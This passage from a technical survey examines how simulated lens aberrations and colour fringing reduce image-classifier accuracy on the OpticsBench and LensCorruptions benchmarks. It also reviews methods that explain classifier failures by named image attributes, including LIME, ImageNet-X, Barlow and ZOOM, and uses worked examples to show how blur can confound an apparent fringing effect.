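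False alarms can also make an artefact seem linked to a class when it isn't. Like the simpler edge-based programs, a learned detector may mistake purple objects for fringes. If it does so with iris petals, fringes will seem more common in photos of irises than they are.

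## How much accuracy lens aberrations cost

Müller and colleagues built two tests that measure how many mistakes a classifier makes with a poor lens. OpticsBench adds one kind of aberration at a time, and LensCorruptions imitates 100 real lens designs. Both simulate the lens, so all the accuracy losses below were measured under simulated blur.

### Two measures of robustness

Researchers call a classifier robust if an artefact does it little harm, but they measure this in two ways. Let $A_0$ be the clean accuracy and $A_c$ the accuracy on images altered by artefact $c$. Some authors report $A_c$ itself, the absolute accuracy under the artefact. Others report the drop from clean accuracy, $D=A_0-A_c$. The two can rank models differently, as these results from OpticsBench show:

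| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on OpticsBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt large | 80.1% | 49.9% | 30.2 |
| Swin v2 base | 80.3% | 49.0% | 31.3 |
| ViT large | 76.0% | 48.8% | 27.2 |
| ResNet50 trained on ordinary and stylised images | 71.3% | 40.0% | 31.3 |

ConvNeXt and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers. By absolute accuracy, ConvNeXt large is the most robust of the four. By the drop, it is ViT large. ConvNeXt large leads ViT large by 4.1 points on clean images and by only 1.1 on blurred ones. The two measures disagree about a pair of models whenever the better one keeps part of its clean lead under the artefact, but not all of it:

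$$0<A_c^{(1)}-A_c^{(2)}<A_0^{(1)}-A_0^{(2)}$$

Absolute accuracy is normally the better guide for choosing a model. On these averages, ConvNeXt large is more accurate than ViT large on both sharp and blurred photographs, so it makes fewer mistakes on any mix of the two. The drop in accuracy is more useful for judging how much a better lens would help. It makes weak classifiers look better than they are because they have less accuracy to lose, and a classifier that guessed at random would have a drop of zero. Swin v2 base and the ResNet50 in the table both lose 31.3 points, but Swin correctly labels nine more of every hundred blurred images.

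### How OpticsBench is built

OpticsBench starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k. It shrinks and crops each image to 224 by 224 pixels before blurring it, so that resizing does not weaken the blur. It groups the eight Zernike shapes introduced earlier into four corruptions of two shapes each: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration. For each image, it picks one of the corruption's two shapes at random. Eight shapes at five severities make 40 kernels, and four corruptions at five severities make 4 × 5 × 50,000, or one million, blurred images. Each shape is added to the baseline lens described earlier, whose focus differs between red, green and blue, so every kernel also produces some colour fringing.

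Severity numbers are only useful if severity 3 coma is comparable with severity 3 astigmatism. Müller and colleagues therefore matched every kernel to the "defocus blur" of ImageNet-C, which spreads each point of light evenly over a disc, by the same amount in all three colours. This blur is based on simple geometry and does not account for the wave nature of light.

In their 2023 paper, Müller and colleagues matched the kernels by starting with an educated guess at the Zernike coefficient, changing it in steps of 0.1 wavelengths, and keeping the kernel closest to the disc overall. They compared MTF50 and the area under the MTF curve in four directions, along with two standard image-similarity scores. They also applied both kernels to two test charts, one with a slanted edge and one covered with random discs of many sizes, and compared how much detail remained.

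The match is approximate, because no coefficient can give a cross-shaped blur the shape of a disc. At severity 3, the astigmatism kernel's MTF50 is within about 0.005 cycles per pixel of the disc's in each of the four directions. That is close enough to test whether the shape and colour of a blur affect accuracy when its size is roughly fixed.

### Losses on OpticsBench

Müller and colleagues report that the average accuracy of 13 selected models falls from 76.6% on clean images to 42.7% on OpticsBench. The models therefore keep 55.7% of their clean accuracy, although the paper describes this figure as the reduction. Across all 72 models, which include older and smaller ones, average accuracy falls from 73.0% to 36.8%.

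These averages combine results from a wide range of severities. The table shows results for a ResNet50 with basic training on ImageNet-1k, and the average for five models that the researchers retrained on each of two specialised collections, Flowers-102 (102 species of flower) and Stanford Cars (196 kinds of car).

| Severity | ResNet50 on ImageNet-1k | Five models on Flowers-102 | Five models on Stanford Cars |
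|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1% | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 54.6% | 84.7% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 76.2% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 29.8% | 59.9% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 47.9% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 39.8% | 11.1% |
| Average of 1 to 5 | 33.2% | 61.7% | 35.2% |

The same blur lowers accuracy by 34 points on flowers and 53 on cars. Müller and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the different learning-rate settings they used in training on the two collections, and partly to the car task being harder, with more classes and more variation within each class. The features that distinguish the classes probably matter too. A blurred flower keeps its colour and rough outline, whereas two similar cars may differ only in a grille or a badge, and either can come in any colour.

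Robustness on one dataset does not reliably predict robustness on another. On blurred flowers, a medium-sized ViT has the highest accuracy at 72.1%, while DenseNet201, an older convolutional network, reaches only 57.4%. On blurred cars, DenseNet201 beats the ViT by 38.8% to 33.8% and has the smallest drop in accuracy of the five models.

Larger networks usually do better, but not always. Among ResNets, accuracy on OpticsBench rises from 26.3% for ResNet18 to 41.0% for ResNet50 and 50.1% for ResNet152, the highest of all 72 models. Among EfficientNets, it peaks at 47.6% for the mid-sized b3 and falls to 41.1% for the much larger b7, although b7 is slightly more accurate on clean images. One possible reason for the drop is that the larger EfficientNets take larger inputs. If a program blurs an image at 224 pixels and then enlarges it, the blur covers more pixels.

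Training matters at least as much as architecture. The ResNet50 in the severity table averages 33.2%, while a ResNet50 trained with a newer, longer recipe averages 41.0% with almost the same clean accuracy. Some of this gap may come from the test set-up, because another ResNet50, trained with AugMix augmentation, scores 40.8% in one of the paper's tables and 43.7% in another. Even so, comparisons between model families are hard to interpret because each family has its own training recipe.

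All 72 models were trained on ImageNet-1k, and none is a vision-language model. Their accuracy losses may not carry over to models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web photographs, which probably include far more blurred images.

Müller and colleagues also tested eight object detectors, which find objects in a photograph as well as name them. Their mean average precision, the usual score, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 46.8 to 25.7, so detectors keep about the same share of their performance as classifiers do. They also estimated how many points a detector would gain if one type of error disappeared. This gain rose from 6.0 to 14.4 for overlooked objects and from 2.7 to 5.3 for wrongly named ones. It fell from 6.4 to 5.6 for misplaced boxes, perhaps because a detector cannot misplace a box around an object it has missed.

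### Disc blur as a stand-in for lens blur

Many developers already test their models on ImageNet-C. If its disc blur ranked models in the same order as real aberrations, they would not need a separate lens benchmark. Müller and colleagues checked this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau=\frac{N_{\text{same}}-N_{\text{opposite}}}{N_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{opposite}}}$$

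$N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and $N_{\text{opposite}}$ is the number in opposite orders. The researchers used a version that also corrects for ties. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

At severity 4, the coefficient between disc blur and each of the four aberrations is between 0.19 and 0.22. A value of 0.21 means that the rankings agree on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Models trained specifically for robustness cause some of the disagreement. Excluding these models, the coefficients are 0.36 for defocus with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism and 0.29 for trefoil, but only 0.06 for coma, which is indistinguishable from chance. Using one of the aberrations as the reference instead of disc blur gives similarly low values, so by this measure no single blur is a good substitute for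 the others.

These coefficients look too low given the models' accuracies. Average accuracy on OpticsBench ranges from under 14% for SqueezeNet, a very small network, to 50% for ResNet152. Models that differ this much should rarely swap ranks, whatever the shape of the blur. Müller and colleagues observe that clean accuracy roughly predicts the ranking under disc blur at severity 1, yet the coefficients they report at that severity are also low, at 0.09 to 0.22. The 2023 paper lists accuracies for five networks trained alike on ImageNet-100, and the τ values calculated from these at severity 4 are 0.6 for coma and 0.8 for the other three aberrations. Five networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the discrepancy is large enough that the published coefficients need checking before anyone relies on them.

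The accuracies themselves are better evidence against disc blur as a complete substitute. The next table averages the same five networks from Müller and colleagues, which have a mean clean accuracy of 78.7%:

| Blur | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 54.4% | 31.1% | 14.9% |
| Astigmatism | 49.3% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| Defocus with spherical aberration | 49.8% | 28.1% | 13.9% |
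| Coma | 53.3% | 30.6% | 21.7% |
| Trefoil | 56.3% | 30.8% | 21.4% |

Disc blur roughly matches the accuracy loss from lens aberrations at low and medium severity, although it understates the loss from astigmatism by 3 to 5 points. At severity 5, it overstates the loss from coma and trefoil by about 7 points. Coma and trefoil concentrate more of the light in part of the blur pattern, which may preserve edges that an even disc would remove.

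Individual models can deviate further. Müller and colleagues found that at severity 4, a wide ResNet and ConvNeXt large do well on disc blur but score more than 5 points below the large ViTs on astigmatism. A ResNet50 trained with the DeepAugment augmentation method does much better on most aberrations than its disc blur result would suggest, but not on coma. When Müller and colleagues padded the images with mirrored pixels instead of black ones, they saw the same kinds of deviation, but milder. Some of the differences in the main results therefore come from how black borders interact with each kernel.

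Disc blur is good enough to tell a fragile model from a robust one. A developer needs blur kernels of the right shape to choose between two strong models whose accuracies differ by a few points, or to estimate the accuracy lost to a known lens aberration.

### LensCorruptions: 100 lens designs

Real lenses have several aberrations at once, and the mixture changes across the frame. LensCorruptions therefore starts from lens designs in a public database kept by the optical engineer Daniel J. Reiley, who draws on patents and other public sources. After removing duplicates and unusable files, Müller and colleagues had 718 designs. For each one, they simulated a grid of light rays passing through the lens to calculate the wavefront error and, from that, the PSF. They did this for one red, one green and one blue wavelength at five field positions: the centre, and 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the way to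 the edge of the field. At each position away from the centre, they used three orientations.

A design file describes a lens but not the sensor behind it, so the researchers had to choose a pixel size. They set the finest pattern that the pixels can represent equal to the frequency at which the lens keeps 20% of the contrast, averaged over colours and most of the field. With this frequency $f_{20}$ in cycles per millimetre, the pixel width in millimetres is

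$$p=\frac{1}{2f_{20}}.$$

The benchmark assumes a sensor suited to each lens. A lens that keeps 20% contrast at 100 cycles per millimetre gets pixels 5 micrometres wide, and a lens with half that resolution gets pixels twice as wide, so its blur covers the same number of pixels. The pixel widths run from 1 to 20 micrometres, with a median of 4.7, which is typical of real sensors. The accuracy losses would be larger if a manufacturer put a poor lens in front of very small pixels.

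The researchers then sorted the 718 lenses by quality, defined as MTF50 averaged over the field, and picked 100 at even steps along the quality scale. This covers good and bad lenses equally well, so the average result describes the whole range of quality rather than the lenses people use most, among which good or bad lenses may be far more common.

Applying 100 lenses at five field positions to the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100 gives 2.5 million test images. Twelve models averaged 81.0% on clean images, 67.8% on LensCorruptions and 48.3% on OpticsBench:

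| Model | Clean | LensCorruptions | OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt large | 83.1% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| EfficientNet b3 | 83.3% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| ViT large | 81.9% | 69.4% | 56.1% |
| ResNet50 | 81.4% | 68.7% | 46.4% |
| EfficientNet b0 | 79.3% | 62.2% | 41.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 81.0% | 67.8% | 48.3% |

Accuracy drops by an average of 13.2 points on LensCorruptions and 32.8 on OpticsBench. ViT large is the most accurate of the twelve models on OpticsBench but only sixth on LensCorruptions, so its advantage over the other models is in severe blur. A developer who chose a model by its OpticsBench score might choose the wrong one for an ordinary lens.

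Models with similar accuracy on clean images can differ widely on images with lens aberrations. EfficientNet b0 is 3.8 points behind ConvNeXt large on clean images and 11.6 points behind on LensCorruptions. The gap widens mainly with the poorer lenses. With the best lenses, both models come close to their clean accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on the position in the frame. Average accuracy is about 71% at the centre of the lens, 10.2 points below clean accuracy, and falls by another 7.4 points to about 63% near the edge. Some of the poorer lenses are out of focus at the centre, which reduces the difference. For a fixed camera, such as one in a car, the same pedestrian is therefore harder to recognise at the side of the picture than in the middle.

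MTF50 predicts these losses well. Across the 100 lenses, its correlation with the average accuracy of the twelve models is 0.86. Kendall's τ is 0.81, so sharpness and accuracy put about nine out of ten pairs of lenses in the same order. The low coefficients for disc blur are consistent with this, because they compare models rather than lenses. An engineer can use MTF50 to predict which of two lenses will cause more errors in a typical classifier, but not which of two classifiers will perform better with a given lens.

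Average MTF50 predicts accuracy less well for poor lenses, whose results scatter more. Lenses whose accuracy varies most across the field tend to do worse than their average MTF50 would suggest. A specification that sets a minimum MTF50 at several positions in the frame would catch such lenses better than one that sets only an average.

### Which severity matches practice

Müller and colleagues regard the OpticsBench kernels as an upper bound on the blur that a lens would cause over a whole photograph. A blur 10 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image corresponds to a blur about 180 pixels wide in an original 4,000 pixels wide, which is more than any working camera produces when in focus.

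Small objects are different because enlarging the crop also enlarges the blur. If a pedestrian 50 pixels tall is enlarged to 224 pixels, a modest blur of 2 pixels becomes one of 9. Similarly, a fourfold enlargement lowers the MTF50 of an image from a good lens from 0.25 to about 0.06 cycles per pixel. The astigmatism kernel at severity 3, a medium severity, has an MTF50 of 0.037 to 0.052, depending on direction, so an enlarged image of a distant pedestrian can come close to that level of blur even with a sharp lens.

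The LensCorruptions results suggest that, over whole photographs, lens aberrations are milder than severity 1. A ResNet50 lost 12.7 points on average in that test, while the ResNet50 in the earlier table lost 21.5 points at severity 1. The comparison is rough, because the two networks were trained differently and the two tests used different numbers of classes. Even so, averages over all five severities, such as the fall from 76.6% to 42.7%, are a poor estimate of the loss in ordinary photography and are better understood as a stress test.

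For a particular camera, matching MTF50 is a better way to choose a severity than going by its name. A developer can measure the camera's MTF50 at the centre and near the edge, adjust the values for any resizing before the classifier, and use the severity with the closest MTF50. If the camera's PSF is known, they can apply it directly instead.

### Whether colour separation does harm beyond blur

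All the results so far mix blur with colour separation, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. The 2023 paper includes OpticsBenchRG, a variant of the benchmark with stronger colour separation, but it may not show which one is responsible.

Müller and colleagues describe this variant in two ways. In the main text, they write that only the red and green channels are spread. In the appendix, they write that the red channel uses the blue channel's wavefront coefficients and green is unchanged. The appendix is more detailed and explains the reddish and greenish kernels shown in the paper. Either way, the kernels differ from the originals in colour and in how blurred at least one channel is.

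The following averages are for the five networks trained on ImageNet-100 without extra augmentation. They leave out disc blur, so both rows cover the same four aberrations:

| Kernels | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpticsBench | 52.2% | 42.4% | 29.3% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| OpticsBenchRG, with stronger colour separation | 53.1% | 43.8% | 31.0% | 23.1% | 18.9% |

Accuracy is 0.2 to 3.0 points higher with stronger colour separation for each of the five networks at each severity. This does not establish that colour fringes themselves help, because the altered kernels may leave more fine detail in one of the channels, and a network can use detail from any channel. The result does show that adding colour separation to an already heavy blur need not reduce accuracy further. It is weak evidence about sharp photographs with narrow fringes, which are more common.

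Comparing OpticsBench with disc blur does not isolate the effect of colour either, because disc blur has a different shape as well as no colour separation. The networks also do better with disc blur than with OpticsBench at severity 1 but worse at severity 5.

Lateral chromatic aberration is mostly or entirely missing from these tests. OpticsBench omits the tilts that produce it. For LensCorruptions, Müller and colleagues moved the centre of each PSF to the centre of the kernel to avoid shifting the image. It is unclear from their description whether they did this separately for each colour, which would also have removed the lateral shift between colours.

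A limited literature search found no test that changes only the colour separation and measures classification accuracy. The closest is the channel-rescaling experiment by Van Hoorick and Vondrick described earlier, which instead measured how well a network located patches.

Such a test would be easy to build. For axial chromatic aberration, a program could blur each image twice, once with the three separate kernels $k_R$, $k_G$ and $k_B$, and once with their average $\bar k=(k_R+k_G+k_B)/3$ in all three channels. For a grey picture $f$,

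$$\tfrac13\left(k_R*f+k_G*f+k_B*f\right)=\bar k*f,$$

where $*$ stands for convolution. The average of the three channels is then the same in both versions, and only the colours differ. For coloured pictures this holds approximately. If the classifier did worse on the version with separate kernels, the colour separation would be the likely cause. For lateral chromatic aberration, the program could shift the red channel by one or two pixels without blurring anything, and compare the result with an image in which all three channels had moved together.

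Either test would need a further control, because a network may react to any unfamiliar colours. When Van Hoorick and Vondrick lowered or raised the colour saturation of their test photographs, either change made their network locate patches less accurately, even though a uniform change in saturation contains no clue to position. An experimenter who wanted to attribute a loss to fringes would have to show that an equally large colour change elsewhere in the picture reduces accuracy less.

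## Explaining failures by named image attributes

Lens benchmarks measure the errors that a known fault causes, but a developer whose classifier fails in use has to find the cause from the misclassified photographs. An attribute-based explanation relates these errors to named image properties, for example "the classifier is wrong nearly three times as often on photographs with colour fringes". This suggests what to try next, such as a better lens or training pictures with fringes.

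Pixel attribution, a more common tool, produces a heatmap of the image regions that influenced one prediction. The viewer has to guess which properties of those regions mattered.

### How LIME makes a heatmap

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes such a heatmap without looking inside the network. The program divides a picture into segments, which are patches of similar colour, and makes many copies of it. In each copy it hides a random selection of segments behind a flat colour. It then runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the visible segments:

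$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{k}\pi_k\Bigl(f(x_k)-w_0-\sum_j w_j z_{kj}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$-th copy and $f(x_k)$ is the classifier's score for the class in question. The value $z_{kj}$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden. The weight $\pi_k$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. The fitted $w_j$ is segment $j$'s contribution to the score. LIME highlights the few segments with the largest contributions.

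Suppose a picture has two segments, a daisy and the sky behind it. The score for "daisy" is 0.90 for the full picture, 0.85 with the sky hidden, 0.20 with the flower hidden and 0.15 with both hidden. Weights of 0.70 for the flower and 0.05 for the sky, with $w_0=0.15$, fit all four scores exactly, so the heatmap highlights the flower. If a lens has given the petals purple edges, hiding the flower hides the petals, their outline and the purple fringe together, so the single weight of 0.70 covers all three.

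Heatmaps computed from a network's own layers are coarser still. In a ResNet50, the last layer with a spatial layout is a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels, which is far too large an area to single out a fringe one pixel wide.

Right and wrong answers can also have nearly the same heatmap. In *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2020) show a red-winged blackbird that a network recognises and a slightly altered copy that it classifies as a red-faced cormorant. The two heatmaps look much alike. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues found that a network trained on stylised pictures sometimes gave a wrong answer even though its heatmap lay on the main object. Lens faults could easily produce the same pattern, because they alter the object's edges without changing its position.

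### Error rates for annotated factors

The simplest way to explain failures by attribute is to have people label the test images with their properties, then tabulate the error rate for each property. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An annotator compared each image with three typical images from its class, chosen because a ResNet50 had classified them correctly with the most confidence. The annotator ticked which of 16 factors, such as pose, background or darker lighting, made the image different, and described the difference in words. Many images had several ticks, so the researchers chose the factor closest in meaning to the description as the image's top factor.

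They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

$$R=\frac{\text{error rate with the factor}}{\text{overall error rate}}=\frac{\text{factor's share of the errors}}{\text{factor's share of the images}}$$

In an invented example, a classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 test photographs, or 20%. Colour fringes are visible in 120 of the photographs, and the classifier mislabels 54 of those, or 45%. The error ratio for fringed photographs is 45/20 = 2.25. They make up 12% of the images and 27% of the errors, which gives the same ratio, 27/12 = 2.25.

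Among the images that an 84%-accurate vision transformer misclassified, texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed or type) were each slightly more than twice as common as among all images. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found largely the same weaknesses across 2,200 models, regardless of architecture or training.

They also used the ratios to study data augmentation, training ResNet50 networks that differed only in random seed and the strength of one augmentation. Stronger colour jitter, which randomly alters brightness, contrast and colour, made the networks more robust to unusual colour and brightness but raised the error ratio for pose, which has no obvious connection to colour. Blurring the training pictures helped with texture and subcategory but also raised the ratio for pose.

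Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that augmentation can harm robustness to unrelated factors, but part of this effect may come from how the error ratios are calculated. Each image has at most one top factor. If images with no factor are treated as their own group, the ratios, weighted by the number of images in each group, always average 1, so when one ratio falls, another has to rise. For example, if a network makes 25 errors, of which 5 involve colour and 10 involve pose, and augmentation eliminates only the 5 colour errors, the network still makes 10 pose errors. But their share of all errors rises from 40% to 50%, and the error ratio for pose rises by a quarter. A developer who sees such a side effect should compare the error rates themselves before giving up the augmentation.

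None of the 16 factors is a lens fault. "Colour" means that the object has a different colour, and "brighter" and "darker" describe the lighting. The annotators could have mentioned blur or fringes in their own words, but neither is among the 20 most common one-word descriptions. This may be because most ImageNet photographs are fairly sharp, or because people comparing photographs focus on the objects in them.

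### Decision trees that find groups of errors

Annotating 50,000 images by hand is expensive. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, let a second neural network do most of the work. Their method, Barlow, has five steps:

1. The program runs every image through a separate ResNet50 and records the values in its second-to-last layer, called features. The researchers use a network trained to withstand small worst-case pixel changes, because people can recognise what its features respond to more easily.
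2. It takes the images of one class and selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier under study is right or wrong.
3. It fits a decision tree, which splits the images into two groups by a threshold on one feature and can then split each group again. The tree has at most three levels.
4. It keeps the groups in which the error rate is well above the class's average and which contain a good share of the class's errors. The researchers used minimums of 10 percentage points and 20%.
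5. A person looks at the images with the highest values of the feature, at heatmaps, and at copies altered to exaggerate the feature, and gives it a name.

A standard ResNet50 misclassified 31% of purse pictures. The error rate was 42% in pictures where one feature was weak, and these pictures accounted for 64% of the errors. The visualisations suggested that the feature responded to buckles. The difference was larger for tiger cats, where the error rate rose from 50% to 88% in pictures without a feature that seemed to be a close-up face.

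Naming the features is the least reliable step. Singla and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe 1,200 visualisations, and for more than 800 the average ratings for ease and confidence were above the middle of the scale. But for one feature tied to white sharks, workers' descriptions included "high contrast lines", "Psychedelic colors" and "triangle". A feature that responded to colour fringes might get similarly mixed descriptions. Of 14 machine-learning practitioners who tried the method, four could not describe the feature in one of the two cases they saw.

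The error rates also need checking, because the algorithm measures each group's error rate on the same images it used to grow the tree, according to the supplement by Singla and colleagues. Some of the excess error may be due to chance, since the algorithm picks the best of many features and thresholds. Testing on new images would show how much of it is real. The supplement also lists 44 examples of features associated with errors, all of them parts, colours, shapes, views or surroundings of objects, such as a dog collar or a green background.

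### Attribute classifiers and ranked words

Gulshad and Smeulders build the attributes into the classifier. They describe every class by a list of attribute values, such as "crested head" and "red beak" for a cardinal. The classifier calculates how well an image fits a class as

$$F(x,y)=\theta(x)^{\top}\,W\,\phi(y),$$

where $\theta(x)$ is a list of numbers that a ResNet152 computes from the image, $\phi(y)$ is the list of attributes of class $y$, and $W$ is a matrix set by training. The product $\theta(x)^{\top}W$ is the image's predicted attributes, and the classifier chooses the class whose list is closest. If the image then changes and the answer becomes wrong, the developer can see which attributes changed with it. In the blackbird example, the value for "orange wing" fell and the value for "red head" rose.

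Classifying images by named attributes need not reduce accuracy much. On a collection of animals, the attribute classifier scored 93.8% and an ordinary one 93.5%. On 200 species of bird it did worse, scoring 76.9% against 81.0%. However, it explains only its own predictions, so a developer using a different classifier would have to assume that the two fail for the same reasons.

In its present form, the method cannot name a lens fault, because all images of cardinals share one attribute list, while blur and fringes vary from one photograph to the next. If a lens blurs the bird, the classifier might report a lower value for "red beak" without identifying blur as the cause. To include blur, a developer would have to label individual images for it.

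A recent method describes the difference between two sets of images in words. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, use CLIP, which converts both images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. For an image with numbers $v$ and an attribute word with numbers $t_j$, the score is

$$s_j=100\,\cos(v,t_j),$$

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The program averages each word's score over each set, subtracts one average from the other and ranks the words by the difference. It needs no class labels. Between ordinary ImageNet photographs and a collection of sketches, the words that rose most included "colorless", "gray" and "cartoon", while colour words fell.

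A developer could compare photographs from two cameras in this way, or failures with successes. The result would describe how the two sets differ, but many of the differences may not affect the classifier. The scores are also correlated, so an image that scores high on "ripe" tends to score high on "red". Gare and colleagues took their words from general collections of attributes. The ranking cannot include colour fringes if the list has no word for them.

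The same paper gives a reason to distrust plausible lists of attributes. Other researchers had improved CLIP's classification by adding descriptions that a language model wrote for each class, such as "red" for strawberries, and these descriptions also seemed to explain CLIP's answers. With class names and descriptions together, CLIP scored 59.5% on ImageNet. When Gare and colleagues removed the class names and left the descriptions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, so most of the accuracy had come from the class names. Choosing attributes from the same pool by looking at images raised accuracy without class names to 19.4%.

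### A fringe effect that is really blur

All these methods can detect a correlation between errors and fringes, but the 1,000 photographs show why a correlation is not enough. The classifier mislabelled 54 of the 120 photographs with fringes (45%) and 146 of the 880 without (17%), so fringes appear to add 28 percentage points to the error rate.

But a lens that produces fringes often blurs the picture as well. In this example, 90 of the 120 fringed photographs are blurred, or 75%. Of the 880 others, only 110 are blurred, or 12.5%. Splitting both groups by blur gives a different picture:

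| | Fringed: wrong | Unfringed: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 50 of 90 (55.6%) | 61 of 110 (55.5%) |
| Sharp | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 85 of 770 (11.0%) |
| All | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 146 of 880 (16.6%) |

Among blurred photographs, fringes make no difference. Among sharp ones, the difference is 2 points. To combine the two rows, suppose that both columns had the same mix as the whole set, with 20% blurred and 80% sharp. The error rate would then be

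$$0.2\times55.6+0.8\times13.3=21.8\%$$

with fringes and

$$0.2\times55.5+0.8\times11.0=19.9\%$$

without. The apparent effect of fringing shrinks from 28 points to about 2. Blur is a confounder here, meaning something that goes with the fringes and also causes errors.

Barlow's tree would handle this correctly if it had features for both blur and fringing. Blur carries 0.12 bits of information about whether an answer is wrong, and fringing carries 0.03, so the tree would split on blur first. Singla and colleagues score a tree by averaging the error rates of its final groups, each weighted by its share of all errors. A split on fringing alone scores 0.243. A split on blur scores 0.358, and adding a fringing split below it doesn't change the score. But if the tree had a feature only for fringing, it would report fringing as the cause of failure, and nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

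The table includes too few sharp, fringed photographs to prove that fringes are harmless. There are only 30, and 4 errors out of 30 are compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Fringes could double the error rate on sharp photographs without the increase being detectable in this data.

Axial chromatic aberration is itself a blur that differs between colours. If it made some of these photographs count as blurred, comparing only blurred photographs with each other would hide part of the harm it does. A developer can split photographs by blur to test whether colour separation does harm beyond blur, but would need to compare photographs with and without the aberration, regardless of blur, to test whether the aberration as a whole does harm.

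### From correlation to cause

The claim that fringes cause errors rests on four premises:

1. The classifier makes more errors on photographs labelled "fringed" than on the others.
2. The difference is too large to be chance.
3. The label marks real fringes and not, for example, purple petals.
4. The two groups do not differ in anything else that affects the classifier.

In the example, the first two premises hold, the third is an assumption, and the fourth is false. Splitting the photographs by blur fixes the fourth premise only for blur. The fringed photographs may also be darker, or show smaller objects nearer the edge of the frame. A developer can split by these differences too, but the groups soon become very small, and some differences will be missing from the labels.

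The fourth premise is easy to overlook in research. Gare and colleagues tested CLIP on fruit in unusual colours, such as yellow aubergines and purple lemons, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 51%. They attribute the fall to colour alone, but they gathered the new pictures by web search, and the set includes sketches, drawings and artificial colourings. Those other changes may account for some of the 30-point fall.

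An intervention avoids the fourth premise, because it compares each photograph with an altered copy of itself. Doctors cannot give the same patient a treatment and withhold it at the same moment, but a classifier can process both versions of a photograph. Let $b$ be the number of photographs whose answer changes from right to wrong when the artefact is added, and $c$ the number that change from wrong to right. With $n$ photographs, the effect on the error rate is

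$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad\text{with a standard error of roughly}\quad\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Suppose a developer adds fringes to the 770 sharp, unfringed photographs. If 40 answers become wrong and 12 become right, the error rate rises by 28/770, or 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. The effect is now clear, whereas the original 30 sharp, fringed photographs were too few to confirm it or rule it out.

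A full test involves adding the artefact to clean photographs to see whether it can cause errors, and removing it from failing photographs to see whether it caused those particular errors. The two results can differ if, for example, strong fringes cause errors when added but the failing photographs contain only weak ones.

Removing an artefact is harder, and so is interpreting the result. Rescaling the colour channels corrects lateral chromatic aberration fairly well, but no simple operation undoes axial blur, and sharpening software adds artefacts of its own. Some failing photographs are also close to being classified correctly, so almost any change will turn a few wrong answers into right ones. If the developer corrects the fringes in the 54 failing photographs and 6 answers become right, those 6 may be due to chance. The developer should therefore run the same correction on failing photographs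 without fringes, and count only the difference between the two groups as evidence about fringes.

Both halves have to hold everything else fixed. For colour separation, that means using the controls for blur and for unfamiliar colours described earlier.

Earlier studies have carried out parts of this test. Doersch and colleagues and Van Hoorick and Vondrick altered colour fringes, but only for networks that predict where in an image a patch came from. The lens benchmarks of Müller and colleagues add artefacts to clean photographs, but do not remove them from photographs that a classifier gets wrong.

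### Edited images and simulated lenses

Several groups have used image generators to change other image properties. In ImageNet-E, Li, Chen and colleagues start from 4,352 ImageNet pictures of animals and change the background or the animal's size, position or direction. They separate the animal from the background using its outline. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then redraws the background or blends the moved animal into it.

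For seven ordinary networks, making the background more complex lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on average, and shrinking the animal to 5% of the picture lowered it by 18.3 points. The researchers also ran a sham edit, in which the model added noise and then removed it, with no change intended. This alone lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 2.0 points, which they consider negligible.

It is small beside 9 or 18 points, but it would be a serious problem in a study of narrow colour fringes, whose whole effect might be a point or two. The edits also seem to change more than the attributes they are named for. Making the background simpler, which should have made the animals easier to recognise, lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Much of the loss probably comes from redrawing the background at all, and only part of it from changing the complexity.

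With Luo, Wang and colleagues' *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), or ZOOM, the user types in the attributes to test. For "eyeglasses", the program compares CLIP's numbers for "a face with eyeglasses" with those for "a face" and translates the difference into a change that an image generator can make. It then adjusts the strength of the change to shift the classifier's answer as far as possible. The attribute's sensitivity score is the average shift,

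$$h_i=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(\hat x_i)\bigr|,$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the image $x$ after the change to attribute $i$. A classifier that told cats from dogs turned out to be especially sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils.

Luo and colleagues tested ZOOM by deliberately biasing the training data. They trained a classifier for perceived age on 10,000 young faces with hair over the forehead, 10,000 older faces without it, and only 100 faces of each remaining combination. ZOOM correctly gave hair over the forehead the highest score. A similar test would work well for lens faults, where a developer could add fringes to the training pictures of only one class and see whether a method identifies fringes as the cause of the resulting errors.

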